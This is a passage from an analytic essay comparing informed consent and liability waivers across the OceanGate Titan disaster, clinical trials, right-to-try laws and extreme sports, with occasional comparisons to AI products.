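OceanGate then left Titan in a Newfoundland parking lot until February, without a cover, although it had a quote for one at $1,750. It towed the submersible more than 2,900 nautical miles during the 2023 season. Dive 88 was that season's first dive to the Titanic. The Coast Guard and the NTSB agree that the company never properly established how strong the hull was, but they differ on some details of the failure. The Coast Guard suspects either a glued joint at the front or the carbon fibre near it. The NTSB concluded that dive 80 and further damage of unknown origin weakened the hull, which then buckled locally.

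### Why consent depends on testing

If the operator of a new vessel skips the tests, it cannot tell passengers how likely the hull is to fail, even if its warning is honest. Informed consent therefore can't replace testing, because passengers need the test results to give it.

OceanGate could answer that its passengers explicitly accepted "unknown" risks. Whether that is enough depends on why a danger is unknown.

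Some unknowns remain after the operator has done the tests that a competent engineer would do. Others remain only because the operator did not run an available test that would have settled the question.

Carbon fibre was a novel material for a crewed hull at Titan's depth, so some unknowns would have remained after any reasonable test programme. But OceanGate could have largely established how many dives the hull would survive by putting a full-size hull through repeated pressure cycles until it broke, although this would have been expensive for a company short of money. Finding the change in the hull's readings after dive 80 would have cost almost nothing, because it became obvious once investigators plotted the existing readings against depth.

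A passenger reading the waiver would naturally assume that its unknown risks were ones OceanGate could not have uncovered with reasonable effort. The company promised in it to take "reasonable steps" to provide adequate training, equipment and skilled staff, and presented the listed dangers as those that would remain despite these steps. To obtain consent to the avoidable unknowns as well, it would have needed to tell passengers roughly that its previous hull had cracked, that it had never tested how many dives the current one could survive, and that the hull's readings had changed since a loud bang the previous summer in a way nobody at the company could interpret. Someone who signed that would have come much closer to giving informed consent. But probably few customers would have signed it, and the company could not have described the change accurately without doing some of the analysis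 it had skipped.

The record of 13 deep dives reassured passengers, but it was a poor substitute for testing. Even if the risk had been the same every time, 13 successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of failure as high as 1 in 5 per dive. The risk was probably not constant, because the Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that damage to the hull had likely accumulated with each dive.

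Deception is a separate problem, because a customer misled about the dive count has not agreed to the risk she is actually taking, however well the company has tested its vessel. "Fewer than 90 dives" was literally true, but the Coast Guard considers the inflated count intentionally misleading. A law against misleading customers could deal with that, but it would do much less about an operator who sincerely believes in an untested vessel. Rush may have been partly sincere, since he piloted the dive that killed him. Seeing the chief executive at the controls may well have reassured passengers, but his willingness to dive was evidence only of his confidence, which lacked the support of those same tests.

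### Adventurous adults who read the word "death"

The waiver mentions death nine times, by the Coast Guard's count. The passengers were adults who had other ways to spend their money and did not need to see the Titanic. If they understood the danger, stopping them for their own good would have been the hard paternalism that Feinberg rejected.

Some people could validly consent to a very dangerous dive in an experimental submersible. In April 2019, an experienced submersible operator joined a test dive in Titan's first hull, heard loud cracking, and afterwards warned Rush that a defect could spread and cause a disaster. A person with that background and full access to the readings could give valid consent.

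The passengers on dive 88 had much less to go on. The waiver listed death as a possibility but not how likely it was, and patients read the same word before routine surgery. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying to see the Titanic might refuse a 1 in 10 chance, and she could not have learned from the waiver which she faced. If she had looked into commercial submersibles generally, she would have found a strong safety record, but it came from operators who followed the protocols that OceanGate ignored.

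The signatures also did not settle who was responsible. Legal experts told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that much would depend on what investigators found, and courts often refuse to enforce waivers in cases of gross negligence. The waiver covered only private claims. If Rush had survived, U.S. Coast Guard investigators would have recommended referring his conduct to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

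### The search, and the rules investigators want

The searchers who looked for Titan had signed no waiver. They used eleven ships and four aircraft to search 12,145 square nautical miles of ocean, an area about the size of Switzerland, and lost a remotely operated vehicle after sending it below its rated depth. The support ship did not alert the Canadian Coast Guard until more than eight hours after losing contact with Titan. OceanGate had no rescue vehicle standing by and had not told rescue agencies about the expedition in advance. No rescue could have saved the five people on board, but the NTSB found that with proper emergency planning, searchers would probably have found the wreck sooner, saving time and resources.

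The cost of a search is a weak argument for certifying every risky vessel, since public agencies also rescue climbers and sailors. It is a better argument for making operators file a dive plan and arrange their own rescue equipment. The Coast Guard investigators recommend requiring advance notice of commercial and scientific dives, with an emergency plan that covers the full depth of the water.

All three investigations recommend making the IMO's voluntary guidelines for passenger submersibles binding. The NTSB also recommends that the Coast Guard commission an expert study and write new US regulations based on it. The Canadian board recommends that Canada apply the IMO guidelines to any crewed submersible that is registered there, operates in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. The last condition would have covered Titan, which dived outside Canadian waters but relied on a Canadian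 ship. None of the investigations recommends a better waiver, although this is partly because accident investigators look for ways to prevent accidents and do not have to weigh safety against a passenger's freedom.

The Coast Guard investigators would go furthest. They want American submersibles that carry anyone other than the owner to be built and maintained to the standards of a recognised classification society. The wording appears to let an owner dive alone in an uncertified craft, which Mill would have approved of. But the rule would stop a fully informed fellow engineer from going along. A narrow exemption for trained test crews would let such people take the risk without opening the vessel to paying passengers.

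## Clinical trials and the right to try: consent added to outside review

Like Titan's passengers, the first people to take a new drug are trying something that no regulator has found safe, and they sign a form saying they understand this. But researchers cannot offer them the form until outside reviewers have examined the animal data and the trial plan. Consent is one of several requirements, and volunteers cannot waive the others.

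The American rules follow the *Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published some years after the Tuskegee scandal. In that scandal, government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The report sets out three principles, and a volunteer's consent satisfies only the first, respect for persons, which requires informed consent. The other two are beneficence, which requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice, which requires the fair selection of participants.

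Two parts of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) put these principles into practice. 45 CFR 46 (2019) governs research that the federal government conducts or funds. 21 CFR 50 (eCFR) covers trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, whoever funds the trials.

### What happens before and after a volunteer signs

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, then applies to the FDA to begin human trials. The table shows the steps after that. Its numbers come from *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a D.C. Circuit case about patients who wanted access to drugs before most of these steps were complete.

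| Stage | People taking part | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 | Animal data, an FDA application and an ethics board's approval |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Phase 1 results on doses and side effects |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Early evidence that the drug works |
| General sale | Any patient with a prescription | An FDA finding that the drug is safe and effective |

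Volunteers rely on a first dose calculated from animal data, and few of them could check the calculation. Under FDA guidance from 2005, researchers find the highest dose that does animals no significant harm, convert it to a human equivalent, and usually divide by at least ten. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, the standard conversion (dividing by 6.2) gives a human equivalent of about 8. Dividing by ten then gives a starting dose of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram, or 48 milligrams for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

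An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the regulations, also examines the plan. It has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. If the board refuses, the researchers cannot ask anyone to volunteer.

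Board review can look like the hard paternalism that Feinberg rejected, since the board may stop a fully informed adult from taking part in a trial. The best defence is that the board makes a judgement most volunteers cannot make for themselves. Letting experts opt out of the board's protection would fit Feinberg's view better, but it would help very few people.

A volunteer reads the consent form only after these checks. Researchers must give her enough opportunity to consider it and minimise the possibility of coercion, which would seem to rule out handing her the form on a ship at sea. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the form to help her understand why she might or might not want to take part, and not merely "provide lists of isolated facts". She can withdraw at any time without penalty. Where appropriate, researchers must also promise to tell her about significant new findings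 that might change her mind, a promise OceanGate's customers needed after the bang on dive 80.

Researchers then raise the dose in stages. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients take the lowest dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three take a higher dose. If one patient does, three more take the same dose. If two or more do, the researchers stop raising the dose.

Spacing out the doses matters too. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Waiting to see how the first man reacted would have spared the other five, whatever their consent forms contained.

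Phase 3 trials usually compare the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo (an inactive substitute), and researchers randomly assign patients to groups. In many large trials, an independent committee checks the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. The researchers set stopping rules in advance because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Checking the data five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. The company must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA, which can halt the trial with a "clinical hold".

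Some dangers appear only in large trials. Pfizer withdrew the heart drug torcetrapib from a trial of more than 15,000 patients because people taking it were dying at a higher rate than those on a placebo. In another trial, the drug milrinone increased deaths among patients with severe heart failure by 28%. A doctor would be very unlikely to notice this increase in her own practice. If 25 out of 100 such patients would have died anyway, about 32 would die on the drug, and each death would look like the ordinary course of the disease. Patients who considered milrinone after the trial could therefore give better-informed consent than anyone who took part in it.

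### Volunteers keep the right to sue

Both sets of regulations forbid consent forms that make volunteers give up their legal rights, or that release or appear to release the researchers, the sponsor or the institution from liability for negligence. OPRR's *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996), a letter from the federal office that then oversaw research ethics, gives examples. A form may not have volunteers waive any possibility of compensation for injury, but a hospital may state that it does not offer compensation if it makes clear that volunteers can still seek it from anyone at fault.

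Spaceflight law does the opposite and requires a passenger to waive her claims before the company can fly her. Clinical trials and spaceflight both require informed consent, so consent alone can't determine whether a person loses the right to sue. One possible reason for the difference is that trial volunteers accept risks largely for the benefit of future patients, while a space tourist buys a trip for herself. It would be harsh to make volunteers also bear the losses caused by a researcher's carelessness.

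The ban on waivers does not guarantee compensation. An injured volunteer may still have to prove negligence, and many side effects are nobody's fault. For trials that pose more than minimal risk, the federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers whether any compensation is available, but do not require them to provide it.

### Children: permission, assent and a limit on risk

Young children lack the capacity to consent to research. The regulations instead require a parent's permission and the child's "assent", which means affirmative agreement rather than a failure to object. The ethics board decides whether the children in a trial are mature enough to assent. It can drop the requirement if the trial offers an important health benefit that is available only through research, so a seven-year-old may be unable to veto a promising cancer treatment.

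Even if parent and child both agree, the regulations limit the risk:

| Type of trial | Limit on risk | Parents who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any trial of minimal risk | No more than in daily life or a routine examination | Usually one |
| May benefit the child directly | The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as the alternatives | Usually one |
| Offers no direct benefit but may yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | A minor increase over minimal risk | Normally both |
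| Does not fit the categories above but could address a serious problem affecting children | No fixed limit, but needs federal approval after expert and public review | Normally both |

There are no comparable fixed limits on the research risk adults may accept for themselves. A healthy adult can volunteer for a Phase 1 trial that offers her no medical benefit, but she generally cannot enrol her healthy child in such a trial if it carries more than minimal risk.

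### How much volunteers understand

Trial volunteers get far more explanation than most consumers, yet many misunderstand what they have agreed to. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies that tested trial participants, or in some cases their parents. These are some of the pooled results:

| What the studies tested | Participants who understood |
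|---|---:|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Ability to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Assignment to groups by chance | 52.1% |

If these results all came from one group, at most about half of its members could have understood everything, and the true share would probably be much lower. People also scored worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words, so a multiple-choice quiz before access to an AI product could overstate how much users understand.

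The exact percentages deserve little weight because the studies varied widely. One had only eight participants, and some researchers questioned participants years after the trial. Tam and colleagues also excluded studies of patients with cognitive deficits, which probably raised the scores. They found that understanding had not improved over 30 years, and *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) still describes it as limited. Critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk, which is worrying because laws on access to experimental drugs are often meant for them. An analysis that Tam and colleagues cite found that better consent forms and longer discussions improved understanding, but multimedia presentations did not.

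A volunteer can also know the facts on the consent form but mistake the purpose of the trial. In 1982, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients and found that they failed to appreciate the difference between research and treatment. They called this the "therapeutic misconception" (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*). *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* describes two forms of it. A patient may believe that the researchers will fit the procedures to her needs rather than follow the trial's design, or she may expect more benefit than is reasonable.

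In a later study, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) interviewed 155 people from 40 American trials. About 24% named no risks or disadvantages, and only about 14% named any that came from the research design, such as the chance of getting a placebo. All 155 had presumably signed forms describing the risks.

*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes this misconception from misjudging the odds. Misjudging the odds matters more for some people than for others. A professional violinist who greatly underestimates a drug's risk of nerve damage in her fingertips has made a serious mistake, even if most patients would barely care about that risk.

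Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* that no earlier intervention to correct the misconception had worked, and that some people feared correcting it would make recruitment harder. That fear suggests why an outsider should check consent forms, since anyone who needs volunteers or customers has a reason not to correct a mistake that makes the trial or product look better.

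### The Abigail Alliance: a claimed right to drugs after Phase 1

Terminally ill patients have perhaps the strongest case for letting consent replace approval. The Abigail Alliance, an organisation of such patients and their supporters, asked the FDA to let companies sell them drugs that had completed Phase 1. It argued that people with no other treatment left face a different trade-off, because they may die while waiting for more evidence. It said that testing the average drug took nearly seven years.

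The FDA refused, replying that most experimental cancer drugs can be lethally toxic and can greatly affect a patient's remaining quality of life, so even a dying patient has something to lose. It also wanted "a reasonably precise estimate of response rate" before a drug became widely available. Phase 1 trials are too small to provide one, and they can also miss serious dangers. If none of 80 volunteers dies, the drug could still kill up to 1 person in 27, at the 95% confidence level.

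The Alliance then claimed a constitutional right to the drugs. In 2006 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the claim two to one, but the full court reversed in 2007, eight to two. The majority found no tradition of access to drugs not proved safe, and said the Alliance was in effect demanding a right "to assume any level of risk". That somewhat overstates the demand, since the Alliance asked only for drugs that had passed Phase 1.

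The Alliance also compared its members to crime victims, who may fight back even if doing so could get them killed. The majority answered that nobody yet knew whether these drugs would save anyone, and cited an estimate that only 5% of cancer drugs entering trials are approved. Judge Rogers, dissenting, thought the majority had merged two separate questions. She would have first recognised a right to try to save one's own life, then asked whether the government had a strong enough reason to limit it.

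The court decided what the Constitution requires and did not rule on what the best policy would be. The majority said the Alliance was free to take its arguments to Congress and the FDA.

### The federal Right to Try Act

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients take experimental drugs without review by the FDA or an ethics board. A patient must have a life-threatening condition, have exhausted the approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug, and give written informed consent. The drug must have completed Phase 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, it must also be in active development, either awaiting an FDA decision or in a trial intended to support its effectiveness, and must not be under a clinical hold. Consent therefore replaces approval only for a drug that has passed some tests and is either still being tested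 or awaiting an FDA decision.

Few companies appear to have used this route. After a year, RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported that only two patients had publicly said they had obtained drugs under the Act. According to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, companies reported supplying 12 products from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. These figures do not show how many patients were treated, although the FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to report that number.

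The numbers are low partly because companies do not have to supply their drugs, and partly because patients could already apply through expanded access, under which the FDA says it authorises more than 99% of requests. The Act removed the need for FDA authorisation, which was rarely refused, and left the company's refusal as the main obstacle.

The Act also generally bars the FDA from considering patients' outcomes unless they are critical to assessing safety or the company asks it to. The agency did not use outcome data for any of the products reported through 2024. Companies worry that the death of a very ill patient could count against a promising drug, so this restriction makes them more willing to supply one. But it also means that the outcomes of patients who take the risk do little to inform later patients' choices.

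### Montana's experimental treatment centres

The Montana Legislature went much further with *SB 535* (2025), which lets licensed "experimental treatment centers" sell treatments that have completed Phase 1 to patients who are not dying. The law covers a patient's "desired health outcomes" as well as diseases. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reported that advocates hoped to attract medical tourists, especially for life-extending medicine. Legislators in both parties had doubts about the bill, as White (2025) reported in *Morals in medicine*.

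The treatment does not have to be in an ongoing trial if a qualified medical institution has documented its safety. The state previously let providers recover only costs related to making a drug, but the new law lets them set their own payment terms. A parent can sign for a child, and the law's consent section does not limit the child's risk or require the child's assent.

The consent form must describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes. The legislature deleted a requirement to mention that new or unanticipated symptoms might appear, so on this point Montana requires less of clinics than the FAA requires of rocket companies. The law also lets a centre record a conversation confirming that the patient understands, instead of collecting a signature. This is probably the better method, given the evidence that longer discussions help, but the law only recommends it.

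State officials then restored some outside review. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires every centre to have a review board of at least five people with no financial interest in the centre, including a doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. The board must approve each treatment protocol and find that the treatment has a reasonable safety profile, but need not find that it works. It must publish a yearly summary of safety and treatment outcomes, and the centre must report serious adverse events to the state within five days. The agreement that patients sign must include the full text of a state law on immunity from lawsuits, whereas a trial's consent form could not even appear to release the researchers from liability for negligence.

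These rules took effect in July 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval that September. WKNO's *Montana takes next step to be an experimental health hub* (2026) reported that many experts feared serious health consequences. Montana cannot repeal the federal ban on selling unapproved drugs, which may limit what the centres can offer.

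### Certification without prohibition

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan would let adults buy drugs whether or not a regulator had approved them. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), she starts from the right to refuse treatment. A competent patient may refuse a life-saving operation, even if her doctor thinks she is being foolish, because the decision is about her own body and she knows best how the risks fit into her life. Flanigan argues that the same reasons support a right to take an unapproved drug. Under her proposal, the FDA would still evaluate drugs and certify those that met its standards.

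The D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar comparison. It explained that the right to refuse treatment comes from the old legal rule that forcing medicine on someone is battery, and that this rule does not establish a right to obtain a potentially harmful product. The court's account of the legal history is fair, but it does not rebut Flanigan's moral argument, because a ban on a sale between a willing buyer and a willing seller still overrides the patient's judgement about her own life.

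A stronger objection is that the ban produces the information on which consent depends. Phase 3 trials are expensive, and companies run them largely because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. If they could sell it after Phase 1, many would have less reason to continue, and patients would have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Buyers would then have less evidence to guide their wider choice of drugs. Legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007) makes the related argument that drug regulation gives companies a reason to produce credible information about their products.

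This objection has some historical support. From 1938, American companies had to show that new drugs were safe, but they did not have to prove that the drugs worked until 1962. The FDA later reviewed drugs from that period and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This is an imperfect test of Flanigan's proposal, because buyers at the time had no official certificate of effectiveness to look for.

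A defender of her proposal could argue that companies would still want the certificate because insurers would refuse to pay for uncertified drugs and doctors would hesitate to recommend them. This seems plausible for an expensive cancer drug, but less so for a cheap pill or for a longevity treatment that wealthy customers buy themselves, which is close to the market Montana hopes to attract. A compromise would allow early sales only while a proper trial continues and require the seller to publish every buyer's outcome.

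The objection applies less directly to AI because companies can record how customers use a model and what goes wrong, which would reveal some failures without a formal trial. But these records, like a doctor's experience with milrinone, may not show whether people would have been better off without the product, and a company that is already free to sell it has less reason to find out.

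## Extreme sports: which risks a signed waiver covers

Skydivers and skiers fall between volunteers in American clinical trials, who cannot sign away their right to sue for negligence, and space passengers, who are required to. Sports operators usually ask customers to sign a waiver, and if one is hurt, a court decides how much of the waiver to enforce. The court may first have to decide whether the danger was part of the activity itself or came from the operator's carelessness, which can matter even if nobody signed anything.

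### Dangers of the sport and dangers the operator adds

In the 1920s, an amusement park on Coney Island had a ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that ran up a slope and knocked people over. James Murphy stepped on behind a friend, fell and broke his kneecap. A jury found in his favour, but the New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict in *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929). Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that anyone who joins in such a sport accepts its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary". Murphy's party had watched other people fall, and the ride would have had no point without that risk.

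Cardozo also wrote that visitors do not accept dangers that are hard to notice, or so serious that they would expect the operator to have taken precautions. He added that an operator may have to change a ride that has hurt too many people. The park estimated that about 250,000 people a year rode the Flopper, and a nurse there remembered some injuries but no broken bones. Murphy testified that he had landed on bare wood rather than padding. If that was true, the New York Court of Appeals considered it a hidden defect that the park should have repaired, but his lawyers had not based their case on it.

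The Supreme Court of California similarly held in *Knight v. Jewett* that operators must take care not to increase the risks beyond those inherent in the sport, regardless of what the injured person knew. Another player's mistake, such as a careless throw in baseball, can be an inherent risk. Liability can also depend on who the defendant is. When a bat flew into the stands at a San Diego baseball game, the jury cleared the player who had let go of it but held the stadium owner liable for not protecting the spectators.

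It is sometimes hard to tell whether a danger is part of a sport. In *Branco v. Kearny Moto Park, Inc.* (1995), a BMX rider sued over a jump with an unusually abrupt change in slope. Jumps are part of BMX racing, but the appeal court left it to a trial to decide whether a badly designed jump is too.

Suppose a customer is on a tandem skydive, harnessed to an instructor who controls the parachute, and breaks her ankle when a gust of wind causes a hard landing. Such a landing is an inherent risk of skydiving, because nobody can eliminate it except by cancelling the jump.

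A parachute that fails to open properly is harder to classify. Some parachutes malfunction even after careful packing, and that risk is inherent in skydiving. If the packer skipped a step, the operator has added to the risk. The injuries might be the same in both cases, so the customer would need evidence of how the operator packed the parachute.

The third danger is a crash of the jump plane. A skydiver needs a plane, but poor maintenance and reckless flying are not part of the sport. In 2019, a jump plane crash in Hawaii killed all 11 people on board. The NTSB blamed the pilot's aggressive take-off and found that the operator had also failed to keep the plane airworthy.

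A skydiving operator needs a waiver to defeat claims over careless parachute packing or a plane crash, but not claims over an ordinary hard landing. In *Jones v. Dressel* (1981), Colorado's Supreme Court enforced a waiver against a skydiver who sued over the crash of a jump plane. A waiver can therefore make customers bear risks they would never have considered part of skydiving.

### When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

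In 1956, Hugo Tunkl entered a research hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles, and signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. A jury nevertheless decided that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant. The judges therefore had to decide whether to enforce a waiver even if the patient had understood it. They refused, in the California Supreme Court's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), and listed six features of agreements that they would not enforce:

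- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation.
- It provides a service of great importance, which some people need as a practical matter.
- It offers the service to anyone who meets its conditions.
- It has much more bargaining power than its customers because they need the service.
- It uses a standard contract and does not let them pay more to keep their protection against negligence.
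- It has control of the customer or her property, which exposes her to its carelessness.

A court can reject an agreement that has only some of the six features, though the one in Tunkl had them all. The California Supreme Court explained that a patient who needs treatment does not really agree to take on the risk of negligence, since "the admission room of a hospital contains no bargaining table". Nobody needs to skydive, so California's lower courts have generally enforced skydiving waivers for ordinary negligence. It is less clear whether they would enforce a similar waiver for an AI product that people need for their jobs.

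Connecticut is stricter about sports waivers. In *Hanks v. Powder Ridge Restaurant Corporation* (2005), its Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to enforce a waiver that mentioned the operator's negligence three times in capital letters. Gregory Hanks had taken four children snowtubing, caught his foot between the tube and the bank of the run, and needed several operations. He and his 12-year-old son had both read the waiver, and his son told him not to sign it, but Hanks thought it so outrageous that no court would enforce it.

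They accepted that the waiver was clear and that Hanks could have walked away. But the operator had designed the run and supplied the tubes, and customers had no way to check either. The operator could also buy insurance and spread the cost among its customers. If it could avoid liability, it would have less reason to be careful, and health insurers and taxpayers would bear some of the cost of injuries.

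These arguments are persuasive for a family going snowtubing or a tandem skydiving customer who has never seen a parachute up close. They are weaker for an experienced skydiver who owns and packs her own equipment, although even she relies on the operator to maintain the plane. The Connecticut Supreme Court acknowledged that most states enforce recreational waivers. Virginia does not enforce any advance waiver of liability for personal injury, so its legislature had to pass a special law to protect spaceflight companies.

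Most states that enforce waivers limit what they can cover. Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy, drowned at a summer camp run by the City of Santa Barbara after the counsellor watching her looked away for up to 15 seconds. Her mother had signed a waiver covering "any negligent act". In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a waiver for sport or recreation generally cannot cover future gross negligence, which means a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. The parents could therefore continue their lawsuit.

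This limit depends on how badly the operator behaved, whereas the *Tunkl* factors mostly concern the service and the customer's bargaining power. In the skydiving example, a single packing mistake might be ordinary negligence, but letting an untrained person pack every parachute without supervision could well be gross negligence, and the customer could then sue despite the waiver. According to the California Supreme Court, however, a few states have enforced releases for gross negligence in motor racing.

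### Duties that a customer cannot waive

Lawmakers can limit waivers further by setting specific safety duties. In March 2022, 16-year-old Annie Miller failed to get seated on a chairlift at Crested Butte in Colorado. By her father's account, he held on to her from the chair and shouted for someone to stop the lift, but nobody did. She fell about 30 feet (9 metres) and was paralysed. Her father had bought their passes online, where he had to tick a box and click "I Agree" to a release that mentioned falls from ski lifts.

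In *Miller v. Crested Butte, LLC* (2024), the Colorado Supreme Court enforced a release against Miller's general negligence claim, even though he argued that a lift operator owes the highest duty of care. But the court allowed a claim that the resort had broken the state's ski safety laws and regulations, which require lift attendants to monitor passengers and respond when something goes wrong. It held that a private agreement cannot remove a duty that the law imposes for public safety.

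Two justices disagreed. They pointed out that the regulation lets attendants choose an "appropriate action", which may include keeping the lift running, so it requires only reasonable care. On their view, breaking it is a form of negligence, and Colorado lets parents waive negligence claims. This is a fair reading of the regulation, but it would let a resort avoid liability for breaking a safety rule by adding a waiver clause to its website.

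The resort had to pay Miller because of this exception. In 2025 a jury found the resort negligent but not grossly negligent (Unofficial Networks, 2025), so the limit on waivers for gross negligence would not have helped her. The jury awarded $21 million but found her 25% at fault. According to Denver7's *Colorado jury awards $21 million to woman paralyzed in fall*, her share of the fault and a legal cap on damages reduced the award to just over $12 million. The cap limits compensation for losses such as pain and suffering to $690,000 (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

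Colorado's courts have also had to consider whether a waiver can cover an accident that happened before the customer agreed to it. An employee driving a snowmobile hit the snowboarder John Litterer at Breckenridge in December 2020. Litterer bought a ski pass about two years later, and a trial court held that its terms had ended his existing claim. The state's Supreme Court heard arguments in April 2026, according to KUNC's *Liability waivers are under the microscope again at the Colorado Supreme Court* (2026). Even if contract law allows such a waiver, it has little to do with consent to a risk, because the accident had already happened.

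The United Kingdom has a much simpler rule. Under section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The section also provides that a consumer does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about such a term.

British customers still bear inherent risks. In 2008, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected a claim by Gary Poppleton, who had severely injured his spine after leaping from an indoor climbing wall. The danger was obvious, and the centre had no duty to protect him from it. A British skydiver would probably have no claim for an ordinary hard landing, but she could still sue over a carelessly packed parachute or a plane crash caused by negligence, whatever she had signed.

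### Parents who sign for their children

American states disagree about whether parents can give up a child's right to sue. In 2002, Colorado's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a mother had signed for her 17-year-old son, a skier. The legislature then passed a law allowing parents to waive claims for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or reckless conduct. The top courts of New Jersey and Washington have refused to enforce parents' releases for ordinary negligence. Florida lets parents release a commercial operator only from claims over inherent risks.

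Supporters say these releases keep youth sports available and affordable. They also appeal to parental authority. In papers backing a bill in the Alaska Legislature, supporters argued that a parent's informed choice to sign deserves "the same dignity and legal effect" as choices about education and medical treatment.

A parent who agrees to a child's surgery does not usually give up the child's right to sue a careless surgeon, so consent to medical treatment is an imperfect comparison for a waiver. A state can let parents decide whether their children ski without letting them waive the children's claims. A child injured by an operator's negligence has to live with the injury and may need expensive care when her parents can no longer provide it.

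These laws are also looser than the rules for other dangerous activities. The FAA does not accept a parent's consent to a child's spaceflight, and medical researchers must normally get the agreement of children old enough to give it. Hanks could sign a snowtubing waiver for his son even if his son read it and objected.

### The rules behind a skydive

The waiver can make skydiving look like a private arrangement between a customer and an operator, but the FAA regulates a good deal of it. Part 105 of the federal aviation regulations includes the following rules:

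- Every skydiver must have a reserve parachute of an approved type. A certificated rigger must have packed it within the previous 180 days if it is made of modern synthetic materials.
- A tandem instructor must have at least three years' experience, 500 freefall jumps, a master parachute licence and specific tandem training. The equipment must include a device that opens the reserve automatically.
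- Nobody may jump over a congested area or an open-air crowd without the FAA's authorisation, or make any jump that endangers people or property below.

The first two rules protect the jumper, who cannot waive them. The main parachute does not need the same approval as the reserve, so the FAA has effectively concentrated on the equipment that must work when something else has failed. This is lighter regulation than certifying every part of the sport, but more than Congress currently allows the FAA to impose for space passengers.

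The rules on crowds and congested areas, like the limits on rocket launches, protect people who have not agreed to anything.

The NTSB listed the FAA's weak framework for overseeing skydiving flights as a contributing factor in the Hawaii crash. Customers may worry about the parachute, but they are unlikely to know that their flight falls under looser rules than an airline flight.

### What an accident record can tell a customer

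A person can judge the risk of skydiving from data on several million jumps a year. The United States Parachute Association recorded nine deaths in about 3.88 million jumps in 2024, or one death per 431,000 jumps. In the 1970s, it recorded an average of more than 40 deaths a year.

BASE jumping, in which people parachute from cliffs, buildings and other fixed objects, is far more dangerous. Søreide, Ellingsen and Knutson (2007), in *How Dangerous Is BASE Jumping?*, counted the jumps and deaths at one Norwegian cliff over 11 years. Here are their figures beside those for skydiving, with a range for the true rate that allows for chance:

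| Activity | Deaths | Jumps | Deaths per jump | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US skydiving, 2024 | 9 | 3.88 million | 1 in 431,000 | 1 in 940,000 to 1 in 230,000 |
| BASE jumping at Kjerag, 1995–2005 | 9 | 20,850 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 5,100 to 1 in 1,200 |

On these figures, a BASE jump was nearly 190 times as deadly as a skydive. The top of each range is only about four times the bottom, compared with about 200 times for suborbital spaceflight. A customer can therefore compare the danger with other risks in her life and decide whether the jump is worth it.

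Someone who makes 200 skydives a year at the average risk per jump has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of dying that year. That average combines beginners with experts who choose small, fast parachutes. For tandem customers, the Parachute Association has estimated about one death per 500,000 jumps over a decade. These figures exclude some deaths on skydiving trips: the association counted 15 skydiving deaths in 2019, which left out the 11 people killed in the Hawaii plane crash.

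The BASE jumping figures are less reliable still because they come from a single cliff. In a separate study of deaths worldwide, Westman and colleagues (2008) estimated that about one in 60 BASE jumpers died in 2002. This is a yearly rate, so it can't be compared directly with the rate per jump, and it depends on a rough guess at the number of jumpers. Wingsuits, which let jumpers fly close to cliffs, have since become more common, so both estimates may be out of date.

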